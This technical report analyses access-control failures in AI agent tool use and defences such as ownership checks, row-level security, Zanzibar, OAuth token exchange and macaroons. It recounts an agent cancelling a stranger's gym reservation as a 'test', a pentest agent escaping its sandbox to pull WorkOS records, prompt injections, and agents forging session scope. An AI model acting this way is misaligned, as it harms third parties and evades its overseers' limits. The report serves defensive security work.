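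| Grackle | Agent's right to the task or workspace, in some tools | The same right, in other tools | None listed by 12 July 2026 for versions through 0.132.1 | None mentioned |

The last column is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaws in MCPHub, MetaMCP and Grackle. People install and run these programs themselves, and whoever writes a vulnerability record usually can't see their logs.

The three flaws disclosed in 2026 support the expectation that developers will protect most operations and overlook a few. Each program made a sensible check in one place and omitted it in another. These flaws are better evidence than the large API breaches, but there are only three of them, and a project that never checks ownership might not attract this kind of report. The records describe ways an agent could cross an authorization boundary, but they don't show that any agent did.

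Maheshwar's timeline describes nine incidents and flaws in MCP software from April to October 2025. Asana's is the only one in which faulty access control could have exposed one customer's data to another. Most of the others involve malicious tools, injected text, or bugs that let an attacker run code. Maheshwar chose the entries and stopped before the three disclosures of 2026, so the timeline can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is.

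In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that text injected into a public GitHub issue could make an assistant read its user's private code and publish it. This entry resembles an object-level failure but isn't one. The user had given the assistant a token that covered the code, and an ownership check on the read would have passed because the code belonged to the user. The harm came when the assistant copied it to a public place.

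### Correct requests, wrong replies

An MCP server can also give one tenant's data to another even when every agent has sent the right identifier. CVE-2026-25536 is one such flaw in the TypeScript software development kit (SDK) for MCP, which developers use to build MCP servers and clients. In versions 1.10.0 through 1.25.3, a server that reused one connection object for several clients could mix up their replies when requests arrived at about the same time.

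Suppose Ash's assistant requests invoice 1041 just as Birch's assistant requests invoice 1042. Each firm owns the invoice it requested, so an ownership check correctly approves both requests. If the server then sends Birch's invoice to Ash, the failure is in delivery, after authorization has finished.

To prevent replies from reaching the wrong client, the server has to keep each client's connection separate, or at least track which client is waiting for which reply. Tests need two clients active at the same time, because the fault appears only then. A tester who just requests another tenant's record and is refused would wrongly conclude that the server is safe. A log of requests would also look normal unless it recorded where each reply went.

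MCP's Python SDK had a different problem, CVE-2026-52869, closer to MetaMCP's. It accepted a session identifier without verifying that the tenant using it had created the session. Here the caller does present someone else's identifier, so checking who owns it would catch the mistake.

Asana's description of its bug fits two possible causes. Its MCP server may have failed to check who owned a project, or it may have sent correct replies to the wrong customers. The incident therefore can't be counted with confidence as an object-level authorization failure, though it does show that an MCP server in a commercial product can expose data across tenants.

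### The gym waiting list

The mechanism is much clearer in the gym case. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) identifies the user as Andrew Bird, from Melbourne. Bird was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the open-source agent runtime that also appeared in the SudoBench audit. He messaged the agent over WhatsApp and had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

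Bird asked the agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The agent found that it could reserve places months earlier than the gym allowed. Booking that early broke one of the gym's rules, but it wasn't an object-level authorization failure, because the reservations were Bird's own.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent told him that the booking system had no authorization check on cancelling other people's reservations. It said it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that the cancellation had worked, which moved Bird up to third. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, published the agent's messages, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes them at length.

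Bird told the agent to undo the change, and it replied that it couldn't. The booking system refused to let one user create a reservation or join a waiting list on behalf of another, and only cancelling lacked this check. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the list, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had told the stranger.

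Bird then asked the agent to write to the software provider about the flaw, and approved the email it drafted. Months before the ABC's report, he had described the experience in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, an essay on the website of Affinda, an AI company. He wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had done so. Bird later deleted the essay and declined a BBC interview, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report.

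The agent seems to have been using Bird's own login, because the system recognized and refused the agent's attempts to act for someone else. If so, the agent had no more access than Bird did, and the booking service was the confused deputy. An ownership check on cancellations would have stopped the agent.

The agent gave Bird the stranger's user identifier, which had 32 apparently random characters, far too many to guess. The agent must have obtained that identifier, or another one that led to the same person, from the booking service. Making identifiers hard to guess therefore gave no protection here, which is consistent with the earlier argument about agents reading identifiers.

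The gym agent indicated in its message that the reservation belonged to another person and that the system should have refused to cancel it. The agent cancelled it anyway and described this as a test. The frontier model in the fake-shop test refused to cancel a stranger's order, so caution about visibly harmful actions in one setting may not carry over to another. However, the two cases involved different models, instructions and tools, and the cancellation helped the gym agent reach a goal.

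### What the gym accounts disagree about

Sources disagree by more than three months on when the incident happened. The BBC's report places it in April 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* gives 30 April without explaining the choice of day. PBS, the US public broadcaster, places it in August. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) lists it under 10 August, the day the ABC published its story. April is almost certainly right, because Bird's essay already described the flaw and the BBC says he wrote it at the time. The August dates probably reflect when the story became news.

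Sources disagree on the order of events. In the BBC's account, Bird wondered whether the agent could move him up the list, and it replied that it had done so by cancelling someone's booking. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also puts Bird's request first. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent made the first cancellation before Bird had asked for anything. ASD's notice says the removal achieved "the task the user requested" in a way he hadn't explicitly approved, which fits the BBC and Axios accounts better.

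The agent's message could fit either version. The agent might have run its test after Bird's question, or it might have been reporting an earlier test when he asked. The booking system's logs could show when the cancellation arrived, but nobody has published them. Bird doesn't tell the agent to cancel a stranger's reservation in either version, and Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) says he never asked it to remove anyone.

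The order of events affects how responsible Bird is. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that it was misleading to describe this as an agent acting on its own, since Bird had asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. That argument is much weaker if the cancellation came before his question. Even if it came afterwards, asking whether something is possible gives an agent little permission to do it in a way that harms another customer.

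The Next Web collected the views of other commentators, who put the blame elsewhere. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget pointed out that AI companies routinely advertise agents by showing them making bookings, and asked whether users should have to specify that they don't want any hacking. Graham Barlow of TechRadar criticized the gym's system for being so easy to break. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system could all be legally liable. Existing Australian law doesn't make clear which of them would be.

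ASD classed the agent's behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving a stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommended that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly when those actions could affect other users. An approval step might have worked here if it had shown Bird that the reservation belonged to someone else. The notice also recommends that organizations scan software for vulnerabilities and use "appropriate authentication processes". Better authentication wouldn't have closed this gap, because the booking system had apparently identified the request as coming from Bird's account but failed to check whether that account was allowed to cancel that reservation.

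Much of the story also depends on the agent's own account. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, reproduces part of the exchange from the ABC, which is some evidence of what the agent told Bird. But the company that makes the booking software told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and the stranger hasn't come forward. Models sometimes report actions they didn't complete, as happened in SudoBench. The agent's details about which operations were denied make its account plausible, but public confirmation from the service would be better evidence that the stranger lost their place.

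### The WorkOS records

In October 2026 an agent got out of its test environment and retrieved customer records from WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software to businesses. A security researcher had been testing the agent, which was built with ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing. The agent first reached an internal WorkOS tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October.

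Sales and customer-facing staff used the tool to look up customers' accounts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists the exposed data as business contact details, account histories, product usage information, and summaries and excerpts of calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. A limited number of the support messages included the email addresses of customers' own users. The company's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), said there was no evidence that the agent had reached application data or the production services that customers rely on.

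WorkOS identified two access control failures. The tool was reachable from the public internet, and it accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended only for local testing. The company also lacked rate limits, and its monitoring didn't detect the activity until the bulk retrieval had ended. WorkOS didn't list a missing check on individual records.

The agent crossed boundaries, because the researcher had no right to any of the records, but the published facts don't show an object-level authorization failure. The tool was meant to let staff look up many customers, so if the stolen access carried an employee's rights, a check on each record would have approved the requests. WorkOS may have had rules about which employees could see which accounts, but it hasn't mentioned any. At McHire, by contrast, fixing the default password would still have left applicants' records open to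 other restaurants.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how many customers the incident affected and whether anyone has misused their data. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which supports the account of who was responsible. The researcher says all the data has been deleted.

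### Why these cases don't give a rate

The case reports can't be used to calculate a rate of boundary crossings, because none of them gives the number of calls agents made or the number of those calls that reached a record the user had no right to access. The gym incident shows that an agent can find and exploit a missing authorization check during an ordinary errand, but not whether this happens constantly or almost never.

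The Asana figures don't show how often authorization failed. Adversa AI calculates that the 1,000 affected customers were about 0.8% of Asana's 130,000 business customers. But customers had to opt in to the MCP server, so most of the 130,000 may never have been exposed to the bug, and the 1,000 could be nearly everyone who had used the server. The 1,000 figure also counts customers whose data was at risk, so it doesn't measure how many times one customer received another's data, which could be zero or many thousands.

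A count of known incidents can't show how common these failures are without some idea of how many stay hidden. Bug bounty reports can't give a flaw rate for the same reason. A single case is also too few to estimate a total with any precision.

The gym incident became public through an unusual series of events. The agent told its user what it had done, the user worked in AI and wrote about it, and journalists reported it months later. If the agent had said only that Bird was now third, he might have assumed that somebody had dropped out. An agent that misreads an invoice number without noticing won't report the error. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent agents that knowingly get around a restriction and underrepresent unnoticed mistakes.

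The two incident databases date the gym case differently, one to April and the other to August, so a count of incidents by month depends on which database is used. The disclosures for Grackle, MCPHub and MetaMCP all came between 2 July and 29 September 2026, but as with bounty reports, this could just mean that more people were looking.

Controlled tests have a known number of trials. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 122 test runs. But the article doesn't specify how many of those actions, if any, involved another person's record, and a single run could include several unauthorized actions. Test designers also choose tasks that give agents opportunities to misbehave, so even a count of only the actions involving other people's records wouldn't give the rate for an assistant that routinely fetches invoices.

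## How much do ownership checks prevent?

An ownership check can stop any boundary crossing if the service knows who the user is, runs the check before acting, and has correct data on who may use the record. It works the same way whether the model misread a number, followed planted text or tried a shortcut. In the fake-shop test, the agents leaked no customer data once their tools had this check. Nobody seems to have measured how often deployed agents meet all three conditions, and each condition can fail without visible signs.

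### The check, step by step

Suppose Ash's assistant calls get_invoice(1042), and the accounting service has a sound check. The check has four steps:

1. The service takes the user's identity from the authenticated session, which belongs to Ash's bookkeeper.
2. It looks up who may use invoice 1042 and finds only Birch's staff.
3. It compares the bookkeeper with that list for the particular action, since a person may have the right to read an invoice but not to delete it.
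4. It returns the invoice only if it finds a match. It refuses if there is no match, and also if the session has expired, the invoice has no listed owner, or the lookup fails.

In symbols, for a user $u$, an action $a$ and a record $r$,

$$\text{allow}(u, a, r) \iff (u, a) \in \text{Permitted}(r)$$

The model chooses $a$ and $r$ when it writes the tool call. It must not be able to choose $u$ or edit $\text{Permitted}(r)$, because either ability would let it pass the check for any record.

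*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that handled customers' orders and identified each customer with a lookup tool. When the researchers added a second customer who came first in the stored data, agents sometimes changed that customer's records or used their payment method. These errors fell to zero when the lookup also checked the street address, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when the data held only one customer. An impostor could still pass this check, because a street address isn't secret. An authenticated session can prevent both mix-ups and impersonation.

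Removing the identity from the tool call isn't enough if the agent can change it somewhere else. Baig and colleagues removed the tenant argument from their hotel tools so that the agent couldn't name a hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around this by forging the session's scope, the data that determined which hotels it could reach. The test setup had left this data writable.

Even the code that reads the user's identity can have bugs. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, and converted them to ordinary ones. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same tenant. They changed the parser to reject anything but the standard form.

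### Three places for the check

Developers can put the check in the database query, in the service's own code, or in a gateway between the model and its tools.

The simplest ownership check in the database is a query that returns invoice 1042 only if it belongs to Ash. If it belongs to someone else, the query returns nothing, so the service has nothing to leak. But developers have to remember to include the condition in every query.

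With row-level security, developers don't have to add an ownership check to every query. *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes rules that restrict which rows each user's queries can return or change. A developer writes the rule once for the invoice table, and the database applies it to every later query, including any whose author forgot to filter by tenant.

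PostgreSQL tables have no row security rules by default, and some accounts aren't subject to them. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and accounts with a special bypass attribute always bypass row security. A table's owner normally does too, unless the owner turns on a setting that enforces the rules. If an application connects through one of these accounts, the database could skip the rules entirely, even if they are complete.

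Baig and colleagues compare two ways to make the tenant filter hard to bypass. In the first, the database gives the application access only to filtered views of each table, so a query that tries to read the full table returns an error. In the second, all queries go through one module of the application, which adds the filter and rejects any query written by hand. The second design needs no changes to the database, but it is weaker because code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's data. The deployment they measured used the second design.

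They also found that the filter can be slow. A user with rights to several hotels needs a filter that accepts any hotel in a set. One version of this filter stopped the database from using its index, and queries took 57 times as long. Rewriting the query fixed this when the tenant column had an index. The slowdown matters for security because developers may be tempted to remove the check that causes it.

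A check in the service's own code can apply rules that are awkward to express in a database, such as letting a manager approve an invoice only while it is a draft. It is also the easiest kind of check to leave out of one operation, as the developers of MCPHub and Grackle did.

A gateway can inspect a call before it reaches the tool, and it can protect tools that the developer can't modify. But to determine who owns invoice 1042, it has to query the accounting service or keep its own copy of the ownership data, which may be out of date. It also can't stop calls that bypass it.

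| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Database, with row-level security | Covers queries whose authors forgot the filter | Powerful database accounts bypass it |
| Service's own code | Can apply detailed business rules | Developers can omit it from an operation |
| Gateway | Can cover many tools at once | Has to get ownership data from elsewhere, and calls can go around it |

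Surapani and colleagues distinguish six possible places for a check and describe a general trade-off. Checks nearer the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks nearer the data. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and a calendar invitation contains text telling it to email salary information to an outsider. A check around the email tool can detect that the recipient is an outsider but not whether the user requested the message. A guard that follows the whole task can trace the request to the invitation, but only a check at the service can stop a call that bypasses the guard.

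Access to invoice 1042 should depend on who owns it, and the accounting service has that information. The ownership check therefore belongs in the service or its database, and a gateway can add a second barrier. If the company can't change the service, the next best option is a gateway that looks up the owner.

### Records that several people share

Checking whether a user owns an invoice is easy when it has a single owner, but an outside accountant, an auditor and a manager may also have access to Ash's invoices. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this problem for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Zanzibar is a central system that stores permissions as relationships between people and objects, an approach called relationship-based access control.

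Each relationship is a short entry with an object, a relation and a user. With names in place of Zanzibar's numeric user IDs, two entries for the accounting service could be

`invoice:1041#viewer@firm:ash#member`

`firm:ash#member@bookkeeper`

The first entry makes every member of Ash a viewer of invoice 1041, and the second makes the bookkeeper a member of Ash. When the bookkeeper requests invoice 1041, the service sends Zanzibar a query of the form "does user U have relation R to object O?" Zanzibar follows the two entries and returns yes. For invoice 1042, the entries lead only to Birch's members, so Zanzibar returns no.

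If Ash hires an outside accountant, one new entry can give the accountant access to all of Ash's invoices, and deleting that entry can revoke the access. Developers can also define general rules, such as that anyone who can edit a document can view it, or that a document has the same viewers as its folder. These rules cover most of the cases where allowing only the owner would be too strict.

Permissions also change, so a check that uses an old copy can be wrong. Suppose Ash dismisses the accountant at noon and adds a new invoice a minute later. A check that uses permissions from 11:59 would let the accountant open an invoice that didn't exist while they worked there. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. In their solution, the service stores a time-stamped token with each new version of a record and sends it with later checks. Zanzibar then uses permissions at least as recent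 as that version.

Google's Zanzibar stored more than two trillion permission lists and performed millions of checks a second, answering over 95% of them within 10 milliseconds. So ownership checks can be fast even at very large scale, though Google needed thousands of servers. Smaller companies can use open-source software such as OpenFGA, which implements the same design, according to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*

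Ownership checks don't help if a service fails to run them or runs them for the wrong user. If the accounting service checks whether the assistant's maker may view invoice 1042, the check may correctly pass even if the person using the assistant isn't allowed to see that invoice.

### Acting under the user's identity

A service credential passes the accounting service's check for both firms' invoices. The assistant's maker could keep the credential and have its own software compare each invoice's owner with the logged-in user. That works, but the accounting service can't catch any call where the developers forgot the comparison.

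Another option is to give the accounting service the user's identity. OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an extension of it called token exchange. In the accounting example, it could work like this:

1. The bookkeeper logs in, and the assistant's server receives a token that identifies the bookkeeper.
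2. The server sends this token to an authorization server, which issues tokens, together with one that identifies the assistant.
3. The authorization server returns a new token for use with the accounting service. Its subject is the bookkeeper, and a separate field identifies the assistant as the program acting for them.
4. The accounting service compares the bookkeeper with the people who may use invoice 1042, and refuses the request.

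Ordinary software carries out all four steps, so the model never needs to handle a token or state who the user is.

Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They also allow impersonation, where the new token identifies only the bookkeeper and the accounting service can't detect that an assistant is involved. Both restore the ownership check, but delegation is more useful after an incident because the service's logs can show which calls came from an agent.

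The standard doesn't determine how the accounting service uses the user's and the assistant's identities, so a service could still grant access because the assistant has broad rights. To avoid this, it should grant access only if the user has the right to the record, whatever rights the assistant has.

The new token can also be short-lived (one minute in one of the standard's examples) and limited to certain kinds of action. But a limit such as "read invoices" doesn't specify which invoices, so the service still has to check access to each one.

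Some agent platforms don't pass the user's identity on. Surapani and colleagues found from the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents that agents run under a service role, with no representation of the person they are acting for. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules covers the connection from the agent's application to the MCP server. If that server then calls the accounting service, its developers have to send the user's identity with the call.

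Developers also lack an agreed format, usable across different kinds of token, for showing that an agent is acting for a person. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposed one, arguing that existing standards provide only the pieces. The proposal was an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

Some jobs, such as sending payment reminders overnight, run when no user is logged in. Token exchange can provide a credential that still works after the user has left. The company could also run the job separately for each tenant, with a credential that opens only that tenant's records. If the job for Ash then tried to open another tenant's invoice, the request would fail.

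### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that three agent-building frameworks don't authorize argument values by default. It also traced what each framework does with a tool call.

LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the tool the model named, usually check that the arguments have the right format, and then run the tool. Developers can add code that observes each call, but this code isn't a mandatory veto. They can also require human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error to the model but doesn't treat the call as a security event.

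The Stripe Agent Toolkit has two limits: a list of permitted actions and a Stripe key with restricted rights. Within those limits, the public code passes on the model's choice of customer, payment and amount. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

A format check can't replace an ownership check, because 1041 and 1042 are both valid invoice numbers even if the user owns only one of the invoices. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. The test shows that the default code runs such a call, but it doesn't measure how often a model would write one.

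The usual reply is that authorization is the job of the integrator, the developer who uses the framework to build a product. This is reasonable, because LangChain has no way to determine who owns invoice 1042, and a rule that suits one company would be wrong for another. If an agent calls the accounting service under the bookkeeper's own login, the service can check ownership, so the framework may not need to. Mellafe Zuvic treats the findings as evidence for better defaults and doesn't claim that any of the projects has a reportable vulnerability.

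But the reply doesn't address what should happen when the integrator writes no rule. A framework could refuse to run a tool that changes data until the developer supplies an authorization rule or declares that the tool doesn't need one. This would require no knowledge of invoices. It would also expose forgotten checks during development, which seems worth some inconvenience given how often developers protect one operation and overlook another. Some developers would probably supply a rule that allows everything, so the change would reduce omissions but not eliminate them.

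### ScopeGate's rules and tests

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that approves or denies each tool call before it runs. No language model takes part in the decision. The operator writes the policy, which has to stay outside the model's reach. ScopeGate then applies these rules in order:

1. Deny the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. For each argument that the policy restricts, deny the call if the value isn't on that argument's list of permitted values.
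3. For payments and refunds, deny the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. If the action must not happen twice by accident, deny the call unless trusted software has supplied a unique key for it.
5. Allow the call only if it passes every earlier rule, and deny it if any error occurs.

The payout call that LangChain ran fails the second rule, because the attacker's account isn't on the list.

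Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls designed to get past it, with tricks such as look-alike characters and the wrong type of data. ScopeGate denied them all. In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 had 40 attempts and saw the reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, which ScopeGate denied, and nine malformed calls. The other two calls were legitimate, and ScopeGate allowed them. In a third test, two models made five legitimate calls each, and ScopeGate denied none of them.

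These tests are small. If the ten legitimate calls were a random sample of normal use, the true rate of wrongful denials could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence ($1 - 0.05^{1/10}$). A confidence interval is less meaningful for attacks because ScopeGate follows fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same call under the same conditions. The main risk is a kind of call that the tests did not include.

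The 48 calls also helped to develop the program, so they aren't an independent test of it. They exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. A rule that denies amounts above the ceiling lets this value through, because it isn't greater than anything. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the error by requiring the amount to be within the range. The error is a good argument for denying by default. Because the same person wrote the program and the tests, outsiders might still find other gaps.

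For Ash and Birch, the bigger limitation is that ScopeGate doesn't check who owns a record. Its second rule only compares a value with a list that an operator wrote. That works well for a merchant with one payout account, but an accounting service would need a separate list of invoices for each firm, because a shared list containing both 1041 and 1042 would let Ash open either one. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the lists to stay fixed during a conversation, so if Ash created an invoice partway through, the assistant couldn't open it until the next conversation.

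ScopeGate checks only the arguments that its policy restricts. If an operator forgot to restrict the invoice number, a call with any invoice number would pass the second rule. The tests therefore show that a small, fixed set of rules can contain the payment attacks Mellafe Zuvic tried, but they provide little evidence about whether such rules can keep many tenants' records apart.

### What a working check still misses

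A correct check can't protect an operation that never calls it. Baig and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a program to analyse their code and confirm that every tool reached the database through the module that adds the tenant filter. Developers can repeat the analysis whenever they add a tool. It would detect a tool that takes another route, but not a filter that enforces the wrong rule.

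An ownership check allows access to any record the user may open, even when the task doesn't need it. In Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, agents with a plausible reason to look at one of the user's other hotels tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the service returned the data all 26 times. Preventing such reads requires permissions that depend on the task.

A similar problem arises when an agent combines records. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads a person's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers a relationship that no single source discloses. Each read can pass its ownership check, and no type of mechanism they reviewed fully limits what an agent can learn from many permitted reads.

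Copies of data create another gap. To help an agent find relevant documents, a company may copy many tenants' files into one search index. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out that search engines rank documents by relevance, regardless of who may read them. In their tests, searches without an authorization filter returned another tenant's data in 98–100% of attempts. Adding a filter eliminated the leaks with negligible delay. Arceo and Narsing work at Red Hat and were testing their own design, but the result is unsurprising because nothing in an unfiltered search keeps tenants apart.

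The filter should preferably run during the search. Suppose the ten most relevant results are nine of Birch's documents and one of Ash's. If the service removes Birch's documents afterwards, Ash's assistant gets only one result, even if Ash has other useful documents further down the ranking. The assistant might then give Ash an incomplete answer, although no data has leaked.

Caches can leak data without any request for a record. If the assistant saves its answer when Ash asks "What is overdue?" and reuses it when Birch asks the same question, Birch could receive a summary of Ash's invoices. The assistant doesn't call get_invoice for Birch, so the ownership check never runs. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends that every component, including search and caches, check which tenant a request belongs to before returning data. It also discusses research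 on systems that reuse computation for prompts that begin with the same text, which can reveal parts of one tenant's prompt to another.

An agent can also retain data after the user loses permission to see it. If the outside accountant loses access to Ash's books on Friday, the agent may still have Thursday's invoices in its conversation history. Arceo and Narsing recommend keeping each tenant's history separate and checking authorization again at every turn. For this to work, the stored text needs a record of its source. Once the agent has combined several invoices into a summary, it may be hard to tell which parts to remove.

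Finally, the check is only as accurate as its ownership data. If someone uploads Birch's invoice to Ash's account and the service records Ash as the owner, the check will let Ash open it. Arceo and Narsing's design assumes that the service assigns the correct owner when it receives a document and that nobody can change the owner afterwards. Making ownership permanent prevents tampering, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct and doesn't suit records that change hands, such as when one firm buys another. Missing data is easier to handle. Baig and colleagues found that their hotel database allowed some records to have no tenant. A service that denies access by default would hide such records from everyone until someone filled in the owner, which might annoy users but would reveal the error.

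## Can capability tokens stop an agent from naming the wrong record?

Hardy preferred capabilities because these references carry the right of access with them. If Ash's assistant can refer to invoices only through capabilities, and it has never received one for Birch's invoice 1042, it cannot request that invoice. It can still pick the wrong invoice from among Ash's own. Some part of the system also has to decide which capabilities Ash should get, and that decision needs the same ownership data as an ordinary check.

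### Names and permissions

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with access control lists, which record who may use each resource. With a list, a program needs the record's name, which anyone can write down, and an identity on the list. The name and the permission can come from different parties. When Ash's assistant uses a service credential, the model supplies the name "1042" and the company that makes the assistant supplies the permission.

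Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They argue that when a name always comes with its permission, the common kind of confused deputy, in which someone names a resource they aren't supposed to reach, "simply cannot occur". In Hardy's compiler story, the user would have needed a capability for the billing file, which they didn't have.

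This works only if the software keeps different parties' capabilities apart. The assistant's maker may hold capabilities for both firms' invoices. If its software searches all of them for one that matches the number the model wrote, it will find the one for Birch's invoice. Miller and colleagues similarly warn against trying every key on a key ring until the door opens. To avoid this, the software should give each session only its own user's capabilities.

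Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program that can send text can't necessarily send a capability. But a language model reads and writes only text, so any capability that passes through it is a string that it can copy into an email or a summary. How well a capability protects Ash and Birch therefore depends on what someone else who gets that string could do with it.

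### Identifiers that are hard to guess

The simplest attempt at a capability is a random identifier that works for anyone who knows it. It must be too long to guess, and everyone who handles it must keep it secret.

GitHub Security Lab (2026) found a case where neither condition held. Spree, a platform for online shops, lets people order as guests without an account. Each guest order had a number and a secret token. But the page that displayed completed orders accepted the number alone, so anyone who had it could see the guest's name, address and phone number. Spree's developers published fixes on 5 February 2026, ten days after the report.

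The order numbers were random but had only nine digits, which gives a billion possible values. At 100 requests a second, an attacker would need about 115 days to try them all. But if a shop had 100,000 guest orders, about one guess in 10,000 would succeed, so the attacker would find an order about every 100 seconds. Longer numbers would stop the guessing but wouldn't protect an order whose number had leaked.

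Spree's order token was a capability, and it would have protected guests if the page had required it. As long as a service also accepts plain identifiers, developers have to remember to require the token in every operation, which they can forget as easily as an ownership check.

### Tokens whose limits nobody can remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that carries limits on its own use. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Anyone with the key can compute the tag, but nobody can work out the key from the tag.

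Suppose the accounting service wants to give Ash's assistant a token for invoice 1041. It chooses a random public value, $\text{id}$, and uses its secret key to compute

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{tag}_0 &= \text{HMAC}(\text{key}, \text{id})\\
\text{tag}_1 &= \text{HMAC}(\text{tag}_0, \text{“tenant = Ash”})\\
\text{tag}_2 &= \text{HMAC}(\text{tag}_1, \text{“invoice = 1041”})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each tag is the key for the next step. The token, called a macaroon, contains $\text{id}$, the two limits in readable text, and only the last tag. When the assistant presents the token, the service recomputes the chain from its secret key and checks that the last tag matches. It then checks that the request satisfies every limit, so a request for invoice 1042 fails.

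The assistant can add a limit because it has $\text{tag}_2$. It computes $\text{HMAC}(\text{tag}_2, \text{“operation = read”})$ and passes on the new tag in place of the old one. To remove the invoice limit or change 1041 to 1042, it would need $\text{tag}_1$, which it never received and can't derive from $\text{tag}_2$. Adding "invoice = 1042" as a third limit would produce a valid but useless token, because no request can be for both invoices.

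Even the model could therefore write new limits without endangering Birch. A mistake might make the token too narrow for the task, but it could not make the token broader.

A service that uses macaroons still needs ownership data. If the assistant held a token limited only by "tenant = Ash", it could add "invoice = 1042" itself. The service would have to look up who owns that invoice to discover that the two limits conflict. It can skip the lookup only if it checked ownership earlier, when it issued a token for a specific invoice.

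Birgisson and colleagues report that *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) includes complete security proofs for three versions of the design. The proofs concern whether an attacker can forge a token or remove its limits, but they can't establish that the service wrote the right limits.

The main drawback is that verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, which also lets its holder create new macaroons. If the accounting service let another company verify its tokens, that company could forge them. Public-key signatures avoid this by using different keys for signing and verifying, but they take longer to create. In Birgisson and colleagues' measurements, one common kind of signature took 458 microseconds, compared with 2.8 for an HMAC.

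### Passing work to another agent

With macaroons, an agent can give another agent part of its authority without contacting the service that issued the token. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure that this could prevent. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The first agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction to read-only access. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

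Suppose the first agent has a macaroon with the limit "operation = read". It can pass on that token or a narrower one, such as one that covers a single invoice for the next five minutes. Any service that enforces the limit will refuse a payment request that carries either token.

This protection disappears if the finance agent has its own broad credential for payments, because it can use that instead. Macaroons also let an agent narrow its token before passing it on, but don't require it to. An agent that passes on its token unchanged gives the next agent all the authority the token carries. The software that connects the agents could prevent this by adding limits at every handover.

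Surapani and colleagues found no framework in the research they reviewed that applied capability principles all the way from the user to the final tool. They also warn that a capability for something as broad as an email API still grants too much access.

### Handles that only trusted software can resolve

Another option is to give the model a handle instead of the capability itself. A handle is a short reference that only the software running the agent can interpret. Unix treats open files similarly. When a program opens a file, it receives a small number that identifies an entry in a table the operating system keeps for that program. The same number in another program may refer to a different file or to nothing.

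*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies the idea to agents. When a tool returns an invoice, trusted software stores it and gives the model a handle, such as INV_42, with a summary of the vendor, amount and due date. The model can plan with the summary and use the handle in later calls. If it proposes emailing the invoice to an approver, a policy engine checks the exact request. A separate trusted program then verifies the approval, retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the request fails.

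SecureClaw stores the authorized caller, session, expiry time, record version and permitted destinations with each handle. If a handle from Birch's session turned up in Ash's, the software should reject it, even if the assistant had copied it exactly. Spree had no such protection for leaked order numbers.

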